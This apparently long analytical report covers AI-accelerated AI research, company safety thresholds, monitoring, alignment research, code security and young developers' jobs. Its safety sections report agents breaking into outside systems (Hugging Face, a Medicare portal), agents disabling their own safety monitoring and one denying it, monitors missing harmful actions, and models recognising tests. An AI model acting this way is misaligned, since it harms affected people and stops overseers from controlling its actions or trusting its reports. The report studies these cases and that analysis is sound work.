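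Newer models have done much better at choosing experiments. Jaffe and Sherburn's *TasteVal* (October 2026) tested this on eight open-ended AI research tasks. Each participant designed experiments and drew conclusions, but the same coding agent ran all the experiments so that coding skill would not affect the comparison. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with experimental compute as the best attempt on each task by any of 24 recruited experts. The models' efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025.

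This matters for the loop because it affects both judgement and chips. If Anthropic's agents made all of its experiments 2.3 times as informative, that would be equivalent to 2.3 times the research compute under Greenblatt's formula, and progress would be about 45% faster. But a recruited expert doesn't know a company's models as its own researchers do, and eight tasks can't cover choices whose results take months to appear. OpenAI found that people still supply most core ideas, perhaps because of those choices, or perhaps just because researchers enjoy having ideas and delegate them last.

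### Evidence that would separate the explanations

McCandlish promised on 5 November that Anthropic would publish its own analysis of the speed of its progress within weeks. The analysis would be most useful if it showed how research compute grew before and after October 2025, even without absolute figures. If research compute grew no faster than before while the index accelerated, Tadepalli's explanation would be much weaker. A sharp rise in research compute just before the scores accelerated would support that explanation.

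The next few models will also help show whether AI is causing the speedup. If the pace is now 1.9 times the old one because Anthropic caught up or found one good method, it should settle or fall back. If AI contributes 0.72 of the extra 0.9 and that contribution doubles as the models improve, the pace would rise to about 2.6 times the old one. Confirming this would take results from several models, at least some of them on new benchmarks, because saturated benchmarks can hide a gain.

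OpenAI has coding agents about as capable as Anthropic's and uses them heavily, but it found only a small acceleration in its own models' progress. If METR is right about Anthropic, then OpenAI uses its agents less effectively, its measurements miss part of the gain, or something besides AI helped Anthropic. The same outside group would have to study both companies with the same index to find out which.

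An experiment inside a company would measure more directly how much AI improves research on a given stock of chips. Anthropic could give a new internal model to half of its research teams a month before the others and keep every team's computing budget fixed. Reviewers who didn't know which teams had the model could then judge how much each team had learned. Teams would have to keep their results from one another, and a month is too short to judge ideas that take a year to show results.

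OpenAI may already have data from an unplanned version of this test. When it restricted Astra to more secure environments in August, many researchers had to change how they used their best model. If agents account for most of the pace of research, output should have dipped in the following weeks, especially in the teams that relied on Astra most. OpenAI would have to allow for the chips it moved to other projects at the same time, but it has the records to do so.

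To find out whether agents could carry on without people, METR could repeat the NanoGPT test with the newest models and larger budgets. A horizon of $30,000 would be nine times the old record but still cover only a small part of the contest's history. If agents still outperformed people per dollar at $250,000, on a problem skilled people had worked on for years, it would be much harder to argue that the loop needs human ideas to keep going.

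## Whether safety work inside AI companies keeps pace

If AI has roughly doubled the pace of progress at Anthropic, the company has about half as long to prepare for each new level of capability. AI companies wrote safety frameworks so that safeguards would be ready in time. In November 2026 Anthropic declared that it had reached its threshold for automated AI research, so outsiders can begin to see how such a framework works in practice once a company reaches a threshold.

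### How a safety framework works

To set a capability threshold, a company describes a way its models could cause great harm, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and estimates how capable a model would have to be for that harm to become plausible. Staff then test new models, and company leaders decide whether any has reached the threshold.

Most of these tests can only show that a model is safely below a threshold, because it fails tasks much easier than a dangerous project would require. Once models pass the easier tasks, the company has to build harder ones, which takes time, or rely on judgement. Anthropic reached this stage with AI research in 2026. In February, Anthropic (2026) placed Claude Opus 4.6 below the threshold, but wrote that confidently ruling it out was "becoming increasingly difficult". By August, its best tests based on research tasks had saturated, according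 to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

A framework also needs a safety margin, because models improve between tests. Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, set a buffer equal to a sixfold scale-up of its models. A year later, the company admitted that it could not predict such buffers with confidence. It also extended the interval between tests from three months to six, to avoid rushed work. At METR's latest estimate of the trend, the best time horizon grows about 1.8-fold in three months and 3.2-fold in six, so the longer interval leaves more room for unexpected improvement between tests.

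### Where three companies draw the line

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have all set thresholds for AI that speeds up or takes over AI research. The table compares Anthropic's 2026 policy with OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* of September 2025.

| Threshold | What reaches it | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A model that could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or two years of progress in one, with AI plausibly behind much of the speed-up | Monitoring of all critical AI development, ambitious security research, systematic alignment tests |
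| OpenAI, "high" | A model that helps as much as giving every researcher a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant | Stronger security |
| OpenAI, "critical" | A superhuman research agent, or a generation of model improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months | No further development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |
| Google DeepMind, acceleration | Use of AI that has made progress substantially faster than in the past | Stronger security, and a reviewed safety argument before large-scale use, even inside Google |
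| Google DeepMind, automation | A model that could do the work of any Google team improving AI, at a similar cost | The same, with stricter security |

A company that doubled its pace of progress by using AI would reach Anthropic's threshold. It would probably reach Google DeepMind's too, since an earlier version of that framework gave a doubling as an example. It would still be far from OpenAI's critical threshold, a fivefold speed-up, which is the only one of these thresholds that requires an outright halt.

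A threshold that is set late and requires a company to halt development leaves little time to prepare. At five times the 2024 pace, a year's worth of progress takes about ten weeks, so OpenAI would need its safeguards ready well before it reached that pace. An earlier threshold with a milder response gives more warning, provided the company acts on it.

At all three companies, insiders decide whether the company has reached a safety threshold. OpenAI's leaders take advice from an internal safety group, and the board can reverse their decision. At Google DeepMind, internal governance bodies decide. Anthropic's responsible scaling officer is its co-founder Sam McCandlish (NDTV, *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*). Since April 2026, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of the board, has been able to request outside reviews of the company's risk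 reports and approve the choice of reviewers. But Mowshowitz concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust (thezvi, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*).

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. The version rewritten in February 2026 promises less, separating Anthropic's own plans from stricter measures it recommends for the whole industry. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the company as writing that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Anthropic can still pause when it thinks it should, but reaching the threshold now mainly commits it to more safety work and reporting.

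### How Anthropic reached its own line

Anthropic's threshold is based on how fast its models improve, not how productive its researchers are. The company clarified this in April, after readers pointed out that the earlier wording could mean either. In Greenblatt's formula, doubling the pace of improvement requires researchers to produce about 3.5 times as much, so a threshold based on productivity would have been reached much sooner.

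A doubled pace meets the threshold only if, as Zinner explains, it is plausible that automation accounts for a substantial part of the doubling and the trend looks likely to bring still greater acceleration. Anthropic also reaches the threshold if it expects a doubling but has not yet observed one.

METR had already found a weakness in how Anthropic assessed this risk. Its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, published in May 2026, agreed that the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 was low but found the evidence inadequate. METR also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before automating all of it.

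Anthropic's next risk report appeared on 14 August and covered its models as of 15 July. In the public version, the company wrote that AI had sped up progress by less than a factor of two, though SiliconANGLE reports that it was less confident of this than before. In the more cautious private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just under two, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but wrote that exceeding two overall "seems plausible". METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private report, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

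Calling 1.97 "less than two" is accurate, but it suggests a gap that nobody could have measured. Even METR's later estimate was far too uncertain to tell 1.97 from 2. Also, if the pace had risen evenly from October 2025 to reach 1.97 on 15 July, it would have passed 2 about nine days later, three weeks before the report came out.

Anthropic had a better reason for placing itself below the line. It was fairly confident that causes other than AI had produced the 2025 speed-up, even if AI had since helped sustain it. METR found it plausible that the July models had crossed the line, but most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking they had not.

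In a November statement quoted by Zvi, Cotra wrote that the line seemed to have been crossed already, judging from METR's study and Anthropic's policy. This doesn't conflict with the researchers' view in July, because nearly four months had passed and Anthropic had since finished training two more internal models.

In the documents for its share offering, Anthropic warned investors on 26 October that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. A week later it added that this had already happened. On 9 November it wrote that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold by itself, though it was uncertain. The next day it announced that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. The two statements are compatible because the second was not about that model alone.

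Deciding based on a forecast is sensible, because benchmark scores can prove that research has sped up only after it has happened. But outsiders can't check the forecast. Zinner points out that Anthropic did not name the future models, say how much acceleration it expected or give a date, and that it had removed forecasts about future models from METR's public report. Two days after the filing, Zinner could find no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page.

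Rodriguez, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, noted that Anthropic had not said what it would do beyond evaluating the implications. She wants the company to carry out its plans, including security strong enough to stop the world's best-resourced hackers.

### What was ready in time

In one case, safety preparation at Anthropic went faster than planned. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that on 6 October, almost three months early, the company finished an automated system for finding jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model past its safeguards. Anthropic aimed to match or beat what all the participants in its public bounty programme could find together. In February, it had only moderate confidence that it could do this.

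On 30 November, Anthropic announced that it was moving more than 100 additional employees to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, having already moved dozens. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company had also set up highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and had found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. It delayed its next large training run to make room for such work. The repairs made the company safer, but their number also suggests that its systems had many weaknesses while very capable models were already working inside the company.

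The plan to monitor all critical AI development is harder to judge. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that in August about 30,000 agents were working at once on Anthropic's most-used internal platform, and that an automated monitor checked every action before the agent could carry it out. That monitoring is extensive, but some critical development may happen outside this platform, and Anthropic has given no date on which an outsider confirmed that the rest was covered.

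A company can also have a safeguard that doesn't work. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic disclosed in August that its filters against chemical and biological misuse had a gap that the company didn't notice for eleven months. Outsiders who had checked only whether the filters existed would have thought that preparation was complete.

### Incidents as a test of safeguards

The safeguard that failed when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 was basic, because keeping a program under test away from other people's systems requires no advance in alignment research. METR later investigated how the agents had behaved, reasoned and collaborated. OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks, which shows that it will give up some speed after an incident but is weaker evidence that it would stop before one.

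In June an OpenAI agent had also broken into a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The government learned of this only in September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026). The prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

The delay of about three months could mean that OpenAI knew of the breach in June and was very slow to tell the victim, or that its monitoring missed the break-in until September. A disclosure deadline would address the first problem, and better monitoring would address the second. Capability thresholds help with neither, because they concern what a model could do, not what a company owes to people its agents have already harmed.

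OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaviour by its agents by 16 October, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents...* (October 2026). Four days later it described two more recent cases in which agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring. One of the agents then falsely denied it. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (October 2026) reports that OpenAI thought this might be harmless over-persistence but had no satisfying explanation. Over-persistence would explain why an agent removes an obstacle to its task, but it doesn't easily explain the denial. Researchers from METR and Redwood Research also found gaps in OpenAI's monitoring of its agents when they tested it.

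The number of published cases can't show whether agents are behaving worse, because it also depends on how much work the agents did, how carefully OpenAI looked and what it chose to publish. A company that published nothing would appear to have the safest agents. For the same reason, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz gives Anthropic credit for revealing alarming information it could have kept to itself. In its own report, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low".

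In August, Anthropic's monitor blocked over 21,000 of the more than one billion decisions made by the company's research and engineering agents, or about one in 47,000. A second system reviewed the agents' activity afterwards, and staff looked at about 50 high-priority cases a week.

These figures still leave out anything both systems missed. Suppose one decision in ten million was seriously harmful, or about 100 in the month. A monitor that caught 95% of them would miss five, which would not appear in the figures. To estimate how many get through, testers have to plant harmful actions and count how many the monitor catches.

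### More effort on safety

OpenAI's documented safety and alignment work grew 77% between January and September 2026, a rate equivalent to doubling about every ten months. Whether safety gained on capabilities depends on how much the rest of the company's research grew. If safety made up 10% of the research in January and total research doubled by September, safety's share would have fallen to just under 9%.

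Anthropic reported that safety work received about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research and development during one week in July. Safety's share of the AI-driven part was about 12%. Safety researchers therefore seem to use agents more heavily than their colleagues do, as a company would want if it hoped to speed up safety work more than capability work. Anthropic calls both estimates conservative and notes that some safety research depends more on people than on chips. METR had planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing power, but Anthropic dropped the check, so outsiders have not confirmed either figure.

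A 6% share isn't necessarily too small, because a good monitoring system may need far less computing power than a large language model. But whether safety is keeping up depends mostly on the trend, which one week's figure can't show.

Goals can also measure effort or results. In April, Anthropic marked a goal of launching several ambitious research projects as achieved, then replaced that goal with more detailed ones for the same projects. Its goal for finding jailbreaks was more informative, because the company could have worked hard on it and still failed.

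Anthropic warns in its prospectus that using AI to speed up research may make capabilities advance faster than it can develop and validate safety measures, according to *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test*. Companies list even unlikely risks in such documents, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, and Business Today's *Anthropic IPO* counts about 80 pages of risks in this one. The warning is still notable because Anthropic says it is using AI to speed up its own research.

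### What agents can do for alignment research

The best evidence that AI can do useful safety research comes from *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026). Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues had AI agents at Anthropic look for ways to reduce ten failures, such as deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), in small, openly available models. The agents reduced all ten, and their best methods worked better than ideas from 28 experienced researchers.

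Carlsmith proposed automating this kind of research first, because experiments can check it. An agent can try a method, measure how often the small model still deceives, and try again, just as a coding agent reruns its tests. A method that works on the small model may not work on larger models, or on failures that nobody knows how to measure. Agents may also find a way to lower the measured rate of deception without removing the deception, as they exploit faulty tests in programming.

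AI is much worse at judging safety research when it has no score to rely on. In *TASTE* (August 2026), Baig, Joren and Benton gave models 92 pairs of safety proposals and asked which proposal in each pair was better. The best model agreed with the experts' labels 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for humans. Guessing would give 50%, and with 92 pairs the margin of error is about ten percentage points either way, so the best model's result was barely distinguishable from guessing. When Sarah Wang repeated the test in November with newer models, two scored near chance and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it.

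Poor judgement matters more as agents produce more proposals. Suppose a company picks one of eight proposals by a knockout contest, so the best proposal must win three comparisons. If the judge is right 77% of the time, the best proposal wins the contest 46% of the time. If the judge is right 60% of the time, this falls to 22%, not far above the 12.5% from picking at random. Agents could then produce many plausible projects for a laboratory while its human experts remained the bottleneck.

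In *TasteVal*, Claude Opus 5.5 used experiments more efficiently than human experts, but it could see the results of one experiment before it designed the next. In *TASTE* it had to judge a proposal without trying it, which may explain the low scores. The newer models' scores suggest that general progress in AI does not automatically improve this kind of judgement, although 92 pairs from a single test are too few to establish a trend.

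### Does good behaviour carry over?

Alignment training is only useful if it changes what a model does in situations the training didn't cover. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov and colleagues, May 2026) found this kind of transfer in older Claude models, which is encouraging. Training a model to advise people who faced ethical dilemmas reduced its rate of misbehaviour to about zero when it faced fictional dilemmas itself. Training on stories about well-behaved AIs also helped, as did training on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow.

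The more obvious method, training the model directly on cases like those in the test, improved its test score but not its behaviour in separate audits. Learning the reasons for good behaviour apparently prepared the model for new situations better than learning the right answers did.

Jack Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) cautions against generalising from such results. Lindsey, writing for the Anthropic team that studies how models work internally, reports that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the experiments by Kutasov's team, which show that wide transfer is possible with the right training, because Lindsey is describing what usually happens. A company therefore can't assume that a method that worked on one model and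 one test will work on the next model.

All such results are harder to interpret when models recognise that they are being tested. In a study METR published in November, agents examined 19 alignment tests and 36 capability tests. Recent models were increasingly able to tell the two kinds apart, often because something in an alignment test looked fake or because the task was an obvious temptation to misbehave. A very low rate of misbehaviour could therefore mean that a model behaves well in general, or only when it suspects a test. Records of how agents act during ordinary work help to separate these explanations, so monitoring is useful for research as well as prevention.

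### Evaluators inside the companies

Companies have begun to let outside evaluators work among their staff. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that six METR employees would have access similar to its own employees', and compared them to the examiners regulators station inside banks. OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as its assessors.

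Earlier arrangements gave companies more control. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, disclose that Anthropic could have vetoed METR's entire review. According to Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI opened internal models to testing for another METR project, but each company could decide which non-public evidence about itself METR could publish.

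| Arrangement | What evaluators can see | What the company can do to their report |
|---|---|---|
| METR's review of Anthropic's misalignment assessment | Anthropic's internal risk report | Veto it or remove any part |
| METR's study of acceleration at Anthropic | Extensive data and interviews | Remove anything that isn't public |
| METR staff embedded at Anthropic | Roughly what employees can see | Require narrow redactions, without a veto |
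| Assessors embedded at OpenAI | Whatever falls within an agreed scope | Remove confidential information and request delays |

Anthropic's formal power over a publication has not been a good guide to how much the public gets to read. It had the most power over the review by Jurkovic and colleagues but removed nothing, and METR made only minor changes in response to its comments. Anthropic had less power over the acceleration study but removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The review covered only a report Anthropic had already written, whereas the acceleration study contained many trade secrets. Embedded evaluators will see even more secrets, so what the public learns from their work will depend heavily on how narrow the redactions described as "narrow" are in practice.

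In a statement reproduced by ETV Bharat, McCandlish argued that evaluators with more access understand more and are better placed to draw attention to a problem. Even if they can't publish the details, they can warn the company's leaders and board directly. The public benefits less in that case, because it has to take the reasons on trust.

Anthropic and OpenAI chose their evaluators and can end the arrangement, whereas a bank can't choose or dismiss its examiners, because their powers come from law. METR takes no payment from AI companies, which removes one source of pressure, but it still needs their permission to see internal information. A company and its evaluators could reduce this problem by agreeing in advance on a short list of figures that the evaluators may always publish, before either side knows whether the figures will be embarrassing.

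### How to tell whether preparation is catching up

The clearest measure would be whether, for each threshold, an outsider confirms that the required safeguards work before the company reaches it. Anthropic's next test could be the other way of reaching the same threshold, with a model able to replace all its researchers. The company does not think Mythos 5.2 is close to this, so it has time to name the safeguards it would need and have evaluators try to defeat them. If it again announces that it has reached a threshold and only then evaluates the implications, its preparation will have fallen behind.

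Monitoring is best judged by how many harmful actions get through, which testers can estimate by planting harmful actions and measuring the share the monitor misses. If agents take twice as many actions next year, the same share are harmful, and the monitor still catches 95% of those, twice as many will get through. To keep the number steady, the monitor would have to catch 97.5%. Testers would also have to use the newest models to plant the actions, since more capable agents are better at hiding what they do.

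Companies could report how long they take to discover each incident and how long they then take to tell those affected. After the Medicare breach, discovery and notification together took about three months. Cutting this to days would be progress even if the number of reported incidents rose, because better detection usually uncovers more incidents at first.

The share of computing power that AI companies devote to safety would be informative if several of them published it every quarter and calculated it the same way. Anthropic has called on other AI companies to publish comparable measurements, but acknowledges that no standard method exists. A share that kept falling while research sped up would be a clear warning, though a rising share would not prove that the computing power was used well.

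Alignment results need tests that developers can't train for. Evaluators could keep a set of audits secret, run them on each new model, and check whether methods like those of Kutasov and colleagues still improve behaviour on those audits. They could also repeat *TASTE* with several hundred new pairs of proposals. A model that judged them as well as human experts do would remove one of the main obstacles to automating safety research.

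## What faster coding does to software security and developers' jobs

Anthropic could repair more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems because it controls those systems. Elsewhere, a repair may depend on a volunteer to write the fix and a hospital to install it. Coding agents speed up the writing of new flaws, the discovery of old ones and the repair of both, but by different amounts, and attackers can use agents too. The effect on developers' jobs also depends on how quickly different changes happen, since agents may take over beginners' work before companies find another way to train experienced engineers.

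### How often agents write insecure code

A vulnerability is a flaw that lets an attacker make a program do something it shouldn't, such as reveal private data. Ordinary tests often miss vulnerabilities because they check that a program works for customers, who rarely try the things an attacker would.

*Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, 2026) tested six leading agents on 450 tasks based on 150 real vulnerabilities. In each task, the agent had to write a function, a file or a larger part of a program in which people had once left a flaw. The instructions described what the code should do but didn't mention security. The agents' code worked in 74% to 91% of the tasks, but even the best agent, Claude Fable 5, wrote code that both worked and passed the security tests in only 25%.

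This doesn't show that agents are worse than people, because Wu and colleagues chose places where human programmers had made the mistake, so the original code would have scored zero. They also favoured large projects and complicated fixes. The agents did worst on flaws that depend on a rule nobody has stated. If the voucher shop asks for a page that displays an order but doesn't say who may see it, an agent might let any customer open any order.

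Results were much better on the 48 tasks in *Secure and Functional Code Generation with Self-Evaluation* (2026), where Claude Code running Claude Sonnet 5.5 wrote secure code 87% of the time. Asking it to write secure code raised this to 91% but lowered the share of code that worked from 94% to 89%, so the share that was both secure and working barely changed. Models from roughly the same period scored 25% and 87% on different tasks, so any single flaw rate for AI-written code mostly reflects the choice of tasks.

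Most comparisons of AI and human code cover older models. Improta, Liguori and Cotroneo (2026), in *What is the Difference Between Me and You?*, took 787,562 functions from public projects and had three families of AI models write versions from the functions' descriptions. They then used static analysis, which searches code for suspicious patterns without running it. Mahmud, Sikder and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Safety*, compared 8,918 C++ programs by people and by three freely downloadable models, and also ran the programs to catch errors during execution.

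| Study and language | What the check looked for | Human code flagged | AI code flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Improta and colleagues, Python | Suspicious patterns | 5.6% | 5.7% to 8.0% |
| Improta and colleagues, Java | Suspicious patterns | 3.0% | 6.1% to 19.6% |
| Improta and colleagues, C | Suspicious patterns | 8.9% | 6.7% to 9.4% |
| Mahmud and colleagues, C++ | Errors while running | 2.6% | 9.3% |
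| Mahmud and colleagues, C++ | Errors on any possible input, within limits | 60.1% | 56.9% |

AI code did worse in Python, Java and the C++ programs that were run. After Mahmud and colleagues adjusted for program length and test results, the odds of a runtime error were 2.15 times as high for AI code. In C, human code had more of the most serious warnings, mostly about writing past the end of a block of memory. The last row covers only the programs on which the checking tool reached a verdict, and after a similar adjustment the results favoured the AI code.

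The size of the gap also depends on whether warnings are counted per function or per line. The AI functions in Improta and colleagues' study were about half as long as the human ones, so the gap is much wider per line, with about 20 warnings per thousand lines of Python for AI code and 7 for human code. Comparing per function is fairer to the models, since both versions do roughly the same job, but Improta and colleagues think the human versions were longer partly because they handled errors and unusual inputs missing from the AI versions.

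In studies of code already in use, researchers have to guess which code AI wrote. Schreiber and Tippe (2025), in *Security Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code*, found no detectable vulnerability in 87.9% of the public files they attributed to AI tools. In *AI Code in the Wild* (2025), people had introduced more than 75% of the vulnerabilities sampled, but comparing AI's flaw rate with people's also requires knowing how much code each wrote. If AI introduced 20% of the flaws, for example, its flaw rate would be 2.25 times the human rate if it wrote 10% of the code, but only about 0.6 times the human rate if it wrote 30%.

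Older models probably wrote somewhat less secure code than people did in several common languages. We don't know whether the agents of late 2026 still do, because the recent tests have no human comparison.

### Old flaws as templates for new ones

Coding agents read the surrounding code before writing and copy its mistakes. In *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) had agents fill in missing code in real C and C++ projects, giving them each task once with secure examples of similar code from elsewhere in the project and once with insecure ones. The share of secure solutions was 35 percentage points lower with the insecure examples. The agents tested included Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

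The effect was much smaller when agents wrote a whole new web application next to unrelated ones. Insecure applications alongside it lowered the share of results that were both correct and secure by only 3.4 percentage points, compared with having no other applications there. An agent has less reason to imitate code that its own task doesn't depend on.

When Sun and colleagues asked the agents to review their own faulty code, the agents recognised the vulnerability in 70% of cases, so they evidently had the knowledge but didn't apply it while writing. Telling them to be careful helped but didn't solve the problem. Automatic attacks on the new code may work better than warnings, because they give agents a quick test to retry against, as they already have for ordinary bugs. In *Secure Agentic Coding through Counterexample-Grounded Feedback* (2026), a program attacked each change and returned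 any successful attack to the agent for repair, up to five times. This improved security in every set-up tested and mostly left the code working.

More code can outweigh such gains. If companies produce 30% more code, as Chen and Stratton found, flaws per line have to fall by 23% to keep the number of new flaws constant. Reviewers were already taking longer over each change. But agents also copy secure code. They wrote more secure code when the neighbouring code was secure than when there was none, so repairing an old flaw also removes a bad example they could copy.

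### What Claude Mythos Preview found

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious, previously unknown vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes a 27-year-old vulnerability in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Another was in a line of code in the video software FFmpeg that automated tests had run five million times without detecting it. The developers have since patched both.

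Anthropic didn't release the model publicly. It gave access to companies such as Apple, Google and Microsoft and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software. By late May, Anthropic and about 50 partners had found over 10,000 vulnerabilities rated high or critical. Mozilla found and fixed 271 in one version of the Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with Claude Opus 4.6.

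The reported number of serious flaws is probably too high. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, compared severity ratings for flaws that both Claude and the software's maintainers had assessed. Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way. As of May, outside security firms had confirmed 62% of Claude's high and critical ratings on open-source code, which suggests a similar reduction. If the same rate applied to the partners' findings, 10,000 serious flaws would become about 6,000, still a very large number for six weeks' work. Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells information about vulnerabilities, but he also calls AI tools incredibly valuable for finding them.

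The security specialist Bruce Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, denies that Mythos is better at finding vulnerabilities than other models, and complains that Anthropic asks for trust instead of releasing details. If he is right, restricting Mythos protected people less than Anthropic thought, because attackers could find many of the same flaws with other models. But the Firefox figures suggest that Mythos is a real improvement over Opus 4.6, although Mozilla may also have searched harder the second time.

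### From a finding to an installed fix

Finding flaws is now much faster than dealing with them. Anthropic publishes a running count for open-source software, whose code anyone can read and volunteers often maintain. Anthropic (2026) gave these totals for 2 November.

| Stage | Number of findings |
|---|---|
| Possible vulnerabilities found by Claude models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
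| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers, some without outside review | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Known to be patched | 629 |

The firms confirmed 94% of the findings they reviewed, so few of the reports are false. But this count includes flaws that someone had already reported and flaws that maintainers don't intend to fix. Maintainers can also be stricter than the firms. Garrity cites the widely used program curl, whose maintainers confirmed only one of five Mythos findings as a vulnerability.

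At the end of August, according to Garrity, the same dashboard listed 26,153 possible vulnerabilities and 421 patches. Over the next ten weeks or so, Claude therefore found about 57 more possible flaws for each additional patch. At that rate of patching, maintainers would need about four years to fix the flaws already reported to them. The true figure is probably lower, since Anthropic misses some patches and some reports won't need one. Even so, patching would have to become many times faster to keep up with discovery.

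In May, Anthropic wrote that serious flaws found by Mythos took two weeks on average to patch. By then, maintainers had patched only 75 of the 530 serious flaws reported to them, so the average probably leaves out most of the slow cases. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly. The Center for Internet Security's *Security Stagflation* reports that backlogs have forced some bug-report programmes, including curl's, to close.

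Companies patch their own code much faster than the open-source projects do. Within three weeks of the launch of Anthropic's security tool for businesses, customers had used Claude Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities, or about 100 a day. The open-source projects patched about three a day in the autumn. The flaws may have differed in difficulty, but a company's engineers also don't have to persuade a stranger that a problem is real or wait for a volunteer to have time to fix it.

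A patch protects only those who install it. According to Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026), organisations took a median of 43 days to fully patch a vulnerability, up from 32 the year before. They had completely fixed only 26% of the vulnerabilities on a US government list of ones attackers were known to be using, down from 38%. These data predate the surge in vulnerabilities found by AI, so AI didn't cause the delay, but it will add to it.

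Writing a patch takes two weeks and installing it takes 43 days, so even if AI wrote every patch instantly, three quarters of the 57-day wait would remain. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* reports that the average time between a patch and the first attack fell from 63 days in 2018 to an estimated minus seven days in 2025, meaning that attacks typically began before a patch existed. These averages cover only the small minority of flaws that attackers exploited, but nobody knows in advance which flaws those will be.

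### When defenders come out ahead

Defenders gain most when they get a capable model before attackers do and can install fixes automatically. Firefox meets both conditions because Mozilla got Mythos early, its own staff could write the patches, and most users' browsers update automatically.

The length of the head start is uncertain. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which could also find and exploit unknown flaws, appeared about five months after Mythos Preview. That is plenty of time to patch a browser, but more than 4,000 flaws that Anthropic had reported to open-source projects still had no known patch in November.

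In *What Anthropic's Mythos Means for the Future of Cybersecurity* (Schneier on Security, 2026), Bruce Schneier and Barath Raghavan expect defenders to benefit eventually, especially where software is easy to patch and repairs are easy to check, as with phones, browsers and major internet services. They think there may be a few years of constant attacks before then. Cars, electrical transformers and old banking systems are much harder to update. For systems that nobody can patch, Schneier and Raghavan recommend tightly controlled protective layers, such as a firewall that stops an industrial controller from communicating freely with the internet.

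Whether a system gets patched depends as much on money and staff as on its age. In *Anthropic Mythos*, Blank predicts that places such as county water utilities, regional hospitals and school districts will stay unpatched for years. Narayanan and Kapoor worry about the same institutions. A better tool for finding flaws would help these institutions little, because they already have more known flaws than they can fix.

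The case for long-run optimism is that a repaired flaw stays repaired, so defenders can gradually eliminate the old ones. But the total number of flaws falls only if people and agents remove old ones faster than agents add new ones. The measurements above can't show which is faster, because one set counts flaws per task and the other counts flaws found.

### Fewer young developers

Employment of US software developers aged 22 to 25 has fallen by nearly 20%, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). The report's highlights measure the fall from 2024, but the study behind the figure, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025), measured it from a peak in late 2022. The study used records covering millions of workers from ADP, the largest US payroll company. When presented in January 2026, the data ran to September 2025 and showed that employment of older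 developers had kept growing.

Newer data show no recovery. Brynjolfsson and colleagues extended the records to June 2026 and looked at all occupations in which AI can do much of the work. Employment of people aged 22 to 25 in those jobs was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with employment of young people in less exposed jobs. The gap was 13% in the first version of the study, in August 2025, and 16% that November. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap.

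The 19% is relative to employment in less exposed jobs and doesn't mean that 19% of the exposed jobs disappeared. If employment in the less exposed jobs had grown by 10%, for example, a 19% gap would mean that employment in the exposed ones fell by 11%.

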